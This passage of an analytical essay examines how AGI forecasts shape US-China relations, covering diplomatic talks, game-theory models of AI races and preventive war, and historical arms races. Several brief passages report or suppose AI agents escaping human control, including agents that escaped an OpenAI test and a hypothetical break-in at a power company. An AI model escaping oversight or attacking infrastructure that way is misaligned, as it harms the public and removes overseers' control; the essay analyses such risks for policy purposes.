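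Amodei made his motives plain by asking for a slowdown and for continued limits on chip sales to China in the same essay. His critics described these terms accurately. But a proposal can favour the United States and still be right about the danger, and accusing him of self-interest doesn't answer the evidence from the break-in at Hugging Face.

Guo's remark is little evidence of what the government expects from AI. A spokesman's job is to defend the official position, and Beijing would have had reason to reject an American plan that kept China behind, whether it expected AGI in two years or fifty. Despite Beijing's rejection of a slowdown, Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini. Triolo thought the obstacle was that the two countries hadn't agreed on basic matters such as what governments should do and which models to test.

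### The Qiushi essay

Two months after Guo's remark, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning much like the ones he had dismissed. The Party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials. The warning appeared on 16 November in Qing Yuan's *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), a long essay that builds on Xi's speech in July.

Most of Qing Yuan's essay covers familiar subjects, such as faked recordings of politicians, criminals using AI to attack water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders less time to think. But Qing Yuan also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect, which could even threaten human survival.

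Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. His opinion carries extra weight because two months earlier he told Thompson that China's political leaders did not share the American habit of seeing AGI behind every development. The journal's editors also seem to stand by the warning, since on 27 November its website republished the part of the essay that contains it, under the title *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

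There are reasons to read the warning cautiously. It takes up one sentence, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The translation is also open to question. Qing Yuan uses *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a burst of intelligence, while the Sina Finance column on Aschenbrenner uses *zhineng baozha*, where *baozha* means a literal explosion. But Qing Yuan also writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", so the idea of AI improving itself is there under either translation.

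In the essay, Qing Yuan doesn't use the term AGI or give a date for the intelligence explosion. The essay is evidence that Party theorists take the danger seriously, but it gives no reason to think they accept Amodei's dates.

Qing Yuan's solutions also differ from Amodei's. Both complain that the technology is developing faster than people's ability to govern it. Amodei would slow the technology, while Qing Yuan wants to speed up governance with better tools to detect risks, trace software flaws and identify fakes. Qing Yuan calls for red lines and insists that AI always remain under human control, but also asks governments to leave industry enough room to experiment.

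Since rival powers can't agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan suggests they start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is a sensible way to begin a long negotiation, but an odd response to a threat to human survival unless the author thinks the threat is distant or that nothing more ambitious is possible.

Qing Yuan's essay also makes China's usual complaints, blaming unnamed countries for repeated export controls, for treating too much of AI as a security matter, and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

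The essay and Guo's remark therefore don't necessarily conflict, because Beijing can accept that AI might escape human control and still reject a slowdown designed by an American company that wants to deny China chips. But Chinese officials will find it harder to dismiss such warnings as fear-mongering now that Qiushi has printed one.

### Two accounts of one agreement

In between, the two governments had agreed to talk. Their negotiators discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers that discussion in a single sentence. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what he and Trump had agreed on AI. The American account is a White House fact sheet that Berkowitz described, and the Chinese account is Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*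 (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Their purpose | To meet on the risks and benefits of SI | To "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
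| The name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Nothing about a new name |

The two accounts agree on the substance but disagree about whether China had accepted Trump's new name for AI. The later Qiushi essay suggests that it hadn't, since it uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. Jiang Yuhao, a Chinese scholar, mocked the change, arguing that a grander name couldn't hide how little AI had raised productivity outside the technology industry, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

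The difference in names is mostly harmless, but it could confuse a negotiation about AI far beyond human ability, which a treaty might have to limit. If American officials call every chatbot "superintelligence", they will need another word for that kind of AI.

Neither account mentions AGI, a slowdown or any limit on what companies may build. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

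The incident channel could be useful whatever happens with AGI. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American company's test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government. A quick message could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. Whether the channel works will depend on details that neither government had made public. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as late as 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

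A week earlier Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had described a broader agenda. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that it would be all over for the United States if it lost the AI race to China. The leader of the American side of the talks therefore believes that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, while the Chinese government has given little public sign that it shares this belief.

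Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", jacquesthibs reports. In September he had been reluctant to add any. Bessent said the two sides had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. That sounds broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean only that a person presses a button when the computer recommends it.

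China's official record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little. Neither government appears to have published results from a separate round of the dialogue in November, a joint text on guardrails, or rules for the incident channel. The November talks therefore seem to have produced a spoken promise that China has not detailed in public. That is some progress since September, when both leaders rejected a slowdown, but guardrails are not the same as a slowdown, and neither government has said what the guardrails would be.

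### Europe and the Paris Call

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has repeated the executives' forecasts more directly than either Trump or Xi, although Europe has far fewer chips and leading AI companies than the United States or China. In May 2025 she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". That November a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, which they said relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang. Her claim was too vague to check easily, and the European Union did not reorganize its policy around it.

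The European Union's best-known response to AI is its 2024 AI Act, which sorts systems by the risk they pose and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Zhou Li describes the European approach as regulation first and thinks it has left Europe behind. By his figures, only 13% of European companies use AI, and Europe buys 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia. The 13% seems to be the official figure for 2024, so it is probably too low now. Europe is also trying to catch up through a €20 billion fund for large AI data centres, but these can be slow and expensive to build. Zhou notes that OpenAI suspended a large project in north-east England in April 2026 because industrial electricity there cost about four times as much as in the United States, and connecting to the grid could take three to eight years.

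Those delays make the date of AGI especially important for Europe. European countries have time to build their own data centres and train their own models if AGI is ten years away, but if it arrives in 2028, they will have to rely on someone else's. In that case, it would make sense to bargain for access now, while every advanced chip factory still needs ASML's Dutch-made machines. RAND's 2025 report *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* called for a plan to prepare for AGI, which would be useful on either timeline. Zhou reports that Europeans are also turning to Chinese open models to avoid depending on a single American supplier.

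France has tried to bring governments and companies into a joint agreement on AI safety. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share alerts with France and Canada under an agreement that their own government hasn't joined.

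## Whether expecting a race brings one about

China's leaders may not share Scott Bessent's fear of losing the AI race, but they might if they concluded that Washington meant to reach AGI first and use it to dominate China. A forecast of AGI in 2027 could then help cause the race it seems to describe. The forecast could lead each country to arm because it can't be sure what the other intends, or tempt a country that expects to fall behind to attack while it still can. It could also attract the investment that makes it come true.

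### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist James Fearon summarizes the usual account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). No world government can punish a state for using force, so each state builds weapons to defend itself. Its neighbours can't tell whether the weapons are for defence or conquest, and even if they trust the present government, a later one may have different aims. So they build weapons too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears.

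AI makes intentions especially hard to read because the same data centre could design medicines, write advertisements or plan cyberattacks, whereas a missile is plainly a weapon. If Washington helped to build a very large data centre only because it feared a Chinese project, officials in Beijing would see the building and could read executives' forecasts of what it might contain in two years, but they might not know that the motive was defensive.

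Whether this fear starts a race depends on what each government wants most. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of a race, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so its expectations about the rival make no difference. According to a RAND newsletter, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States and China could end up in this dilemma.

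Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the two countries face a trust dilemma instead. A race to superintelligence could lead to war, a loss of control over AI or the end of liberal democracy, so each side should prefer that both hold back, even over racing alone. Each would then race mainly because it believes the other will.

Whether a state races can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and holding back alone 0. If the state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2.4 on average and racing 2.2, so it holds back. If a speech or a forecast lowers its estimate to 40%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so it races, even if the rival's plans have not changed.

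This only works if both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins suggests he would rather win. If so, China can't get the United States to hold back just by promising to do the same.

Restraint can be easier to sustain when states interact repeatedly, because a state that cheats can expect to be punished later. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of such interactions. But Fearon gives an example in which repetition doesn't help. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim of a successful shot can't retaliate later. A government that believes AGI will bring permanent dominance is in the same position, so that belief removes one of the usual reasons to keep an agreement.

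States can also end up at war because they misjudge each other's strength. Before Russia and Japan fought in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. The two estimates couldn't both have been right. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians because they would have had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing its plans would have made those plans less likely to work.

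A government with a secret AI system would have the same difficulty. It could convince its rival only by showing what the system could do, which would help the rival prepare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that hackers could secretly compromise a country's systems, so the country might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

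Two states can fight even if they understand each other's strength and intentions perfectly. A state that is weaker now but expects to become stronger would like to avoid war by promising its rival a generous share of whatever they are disputing. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can force it to. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

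Powell (2006) expresses the argument as a simple inequality, based on Fearon's model. Let *d* be the share of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before the shift rather than after it, and the right side is the cost of the war.

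Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and that AGI would raise the rising state's chance of winning from 40% to 70%. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80%, which is worth 48% of the original stake. If it waits, a war would by then be worth 56% to the rising state, so the rising state could demand that much and leave only 44%. The declining state therefore does better by starting a war now.

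If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, the inequality can't hold, because Δ can't be greater than 1. In this model, a full nuclear war is therefore never worth starting to prevent a shift in power. Sabotage would destroy much less. If it destroyed only 5%, an expected shift of a little over five percentage points would be enough to justify it. The preventive motive is therefore more likely to lead to attacks on data centres than to nuclear war, as the proposal for deterrence through sabotage assumes, and the danger is that those attacks would escalate. The comparison is rough, because a war in the model settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage might delay a rival by a few months.

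The speed of the shift matters more than its date. If the same 30 points came in ten yearly steps of three, the left side would be only 0.024 each year, and the two states could adjust their bargain as the balance shifted. AGI in 2027 that changed the balance slowly would give a rival less reason to attack than AGI in 2045 that changed it within months. The forecast date still matters because the declining state uses it to judge how long it has left to act.

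A mistaken forecast could have the same effect as a correct one, because governments act on the shift in power they expect. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

Instead of fighting, the two states could negotiate about whatever is causing the shift, for instance by limiting the size of data centres. They might also trade chips. Powell describes another result of Fearon's, about bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power, such as strategic territory. As long as a small concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides never fight, because each time one side demands only as much as the other will tolerate. By this logic, the United States could sell China a limited number of chips as part of a bargain without making war more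 likely. The result would not hold if, past some threshold, a few more chips brought dominance.

### Forecasts that attract money

Sarma and colleagues point out in their RAND review that forecasts can change what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract funding and researchers, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow progress.

Their example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The Semiconductor Industry Association used this observation as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so chip designers, equipment makers and investors could all prepare for the same dates. Companies knew they would fall behind if they missed those dates. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore himself calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

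A shared date for AGI could work similarly if chip makers, power companies and AI laboratories all built for 2028 because they expected the others to be ready. But people may not agree on whether a system is AGI, whereas engineers could count the components on a chip. Chip makers could also fund each generation largely from sales of the previous one, while AI companies have to raise much of the money before they know whether the next system will earn it back.

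Extra money may also bring AGI forward by less than one might expect. With training compute growing four- to sixfold a year, a company that doubles its budget gets the computing power it would otherwise have had five or six months later. If nothing else mattered, a forecast that persuaded investors to double their spending would bring AGI forward by about that long. Forecasts may have a larger effect by sustaining this growth, which can't continue for long unless investors keep believing it will be profitable.

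This mechanism doesn't require hostility between countries, but it can worsen the security dilemma. Chinese officials may see large private American investments in data centres as a national programme, especially when American officials describe them as a race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that the race exists and shows what makes it more or less dangerous.

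Each team has a level of capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

The maximum, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is high, the most capable team will probably win even if it is careful. If *μ* is low, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and any of them can win by taking more risks.

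A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters if it wins, and it wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at

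*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* still at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
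|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. Having more teams makes it more dangerous in these examples, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

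The most surprising result is that a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes only the precautions its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution, and it is a reason to worry when companies tell each other how close they are to AGI. Inspections could have the same drawback if they revealed each side's progress. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

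The model doesn't include a date for AGI, so a forecast of 2027 rather than 2045 can change the risk only by changing *μ*, *n*, *e* or what the teams know. An early date could lower *μ*, because a team with a year left can't do much to become more skilled but can still skip its safety tests. If *μ* fell from 1.5 to 1, the chance of disaster for two bitter rivals who knew nothing would rise from 25% to 50%. An early date could also persuade more companies or governments to enter the race, and it could increase enmity if officials described AGI as a prize that only one country could win. A company that announced it was a year away from AGI would also give its rivals information.

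The model omits the most obvious benefit of a later date, that safety research could make precautions less burdensome. It also assumes that every team races, so we can't use it to determine whether a forecast would start a race.

### The missile gap

The United States has twice entered an arms race partly because it overestimated a rival. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by mid-1959. In August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

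In September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union probably had about four, and the missile gap was in America's favour.

Learning this didn't stop the American build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and greater capacity to make land-based missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a build-up that mistaken American fears of a missile gap had helped to cause.

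The missile race had causes besides the false estimates. The United States had begun developing its first intercontinental missile and its missile submarines before Sputnik, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want missiles that could reach America. Without the false estimates, there would probably still have been a race, though perhaps a slower and smaller one.

Satellites could count missile launchers, but they can't show what an AI model can do. But Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so Americans know more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1958. The missile estimates were about a rival, while AI executives are mainly predicting what their own companies will build. The closest equivalent to the missile gap would be the claim that China is also about to build AGI.

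### The German atomic bomb

The Allies' fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a very powerful bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The American project that eventually followed cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The German project cost about 8 million reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million.

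Forecasts of when a bomb would be ready helped produce this difference. In July 1941 a British scientific committee reported that there could be enough material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. This was about a year and a half too early, but it helped persuade the American government to make a serious effort. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that physicists told him in 1942 not to count on anything for three or four years. He expected the war to be decided sooner and gave up on a bomb. The German forecast wasn't unreasonable, since the Americans succeeded three years later, but it helped ensure that Germany would have no bomb by then. Germany might well have failed anyway, because its factories were under attack and materials were short.

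In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project went on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left once he learned there wasn't one. Almost none of his colleagues followed him. The United States used the weapon on Japan the next August. The American project, which was meant to beat Germany, had helped push the Soviet Union to speed up its own programme, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

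The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they would have been reckless to assume that it had no bomb project. The United States and China are at peace, and they have time to ask each other questions and look for evidence. An American bomb built in needless haste also stayed under American control, since a bomb can't act on its own, but an AI built that way might not.

### What players do in crisis exercises

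Researchers cannot experiment by giving real governments different forecasts, but they can watch what people do in an imagined crisis. RAND has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After AGI" series, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exercises work. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and technology otherwise much as they are today. They usually play the president's senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Experts brief the players, who then discuss what the president should do. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

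*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of six RAND runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario that bears most directly on a race. Players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had built what it considered AGI and asked the government for support.

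Players disagreed about how to respond to the same news. Those who thought AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

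In another scenario, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first around Taiwan. If the cause was AI agents that had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to stop the agents from spreading. Smith and colleagues report that players considered these responses incompatible. A government that already expected China to attack could therefore blame it by mistake and choose the wrong response.

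*Intelligence Rising*, an older game about the future of AI, has produced similar warnings. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and concluded that AI races were destabilizing and international cooperation crucial. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Because the moderator made that judgement, the session is evidence of what players on the American team might do but not of how Beijing would respond.

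The RAND exercises have a similar weakness. In "Two Moonshots", players are told at the start that China is racing, so the exercise can't show whether a forecast would have started the race. All the scenarios are set within 18 months, so nobody can compare them with crises in 2045. In the four runs of the cyberattack scenario, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. Girven says the exercises aim at preparedness rather than prediction, and Smith and colleagues say they would need many more runs to judge which policies are best.

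Exercises can also influence forecasts. The *AI 2027* scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and Vance read it. If officials then took part in exercises and behaved as the scenario had led them to expect, the agreement between the exercises and the scenario would be weak evidence of how a real crisis would go.

### Forecasts without races, and races without forecasts

News of a race can also lead people to look for a way out of it, as it did with the "Two Moonshots" players who wanted an understanding with China. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race believe, rivals have strong reasons to fear each other's projects and go to war over them, and both would gain from stopping. They conclude that cooperation is achievable. Sarma and colleagues add that a shared timeline can help people coordinate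 safety research and prepare regulations.

Events in 2026 partly fit this. Amodei asked for a slowdown because he believed powerful AI was close, and American and Chinese officials agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI. But the break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed people. Neither government has accepted a slowdown, so a forecast may be enough to start talks but not to make them succeed.

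Countries and companies may also race for reasons that don't depend on forecasts of AGI, and this competition would continue if executives stopped making predictions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers, and would want better models than their rivals even if they expected AGI in 2045. China wants its own chips partly because American export controls have made the supply of foreign ones unreliable. The United States and China will both spend heavily on AI even if it is only as useful as electricity.

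Ordinary competition is less dangerous, though, because a company that loses customers can try again next year. A government that believes the winner will dominate permanently has a reason to skip safety tests, break agreements or attack a rival's data centres. Forecasts of AGI don't have to include that belief. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027 and spread slowly, for example, would give Beijing little reason to panic. Executives who want to warn governments without starting a race could say more clearly which parts of their forecast they are confident about.

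Keeping forecasts secret would not necessarily be safer. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.
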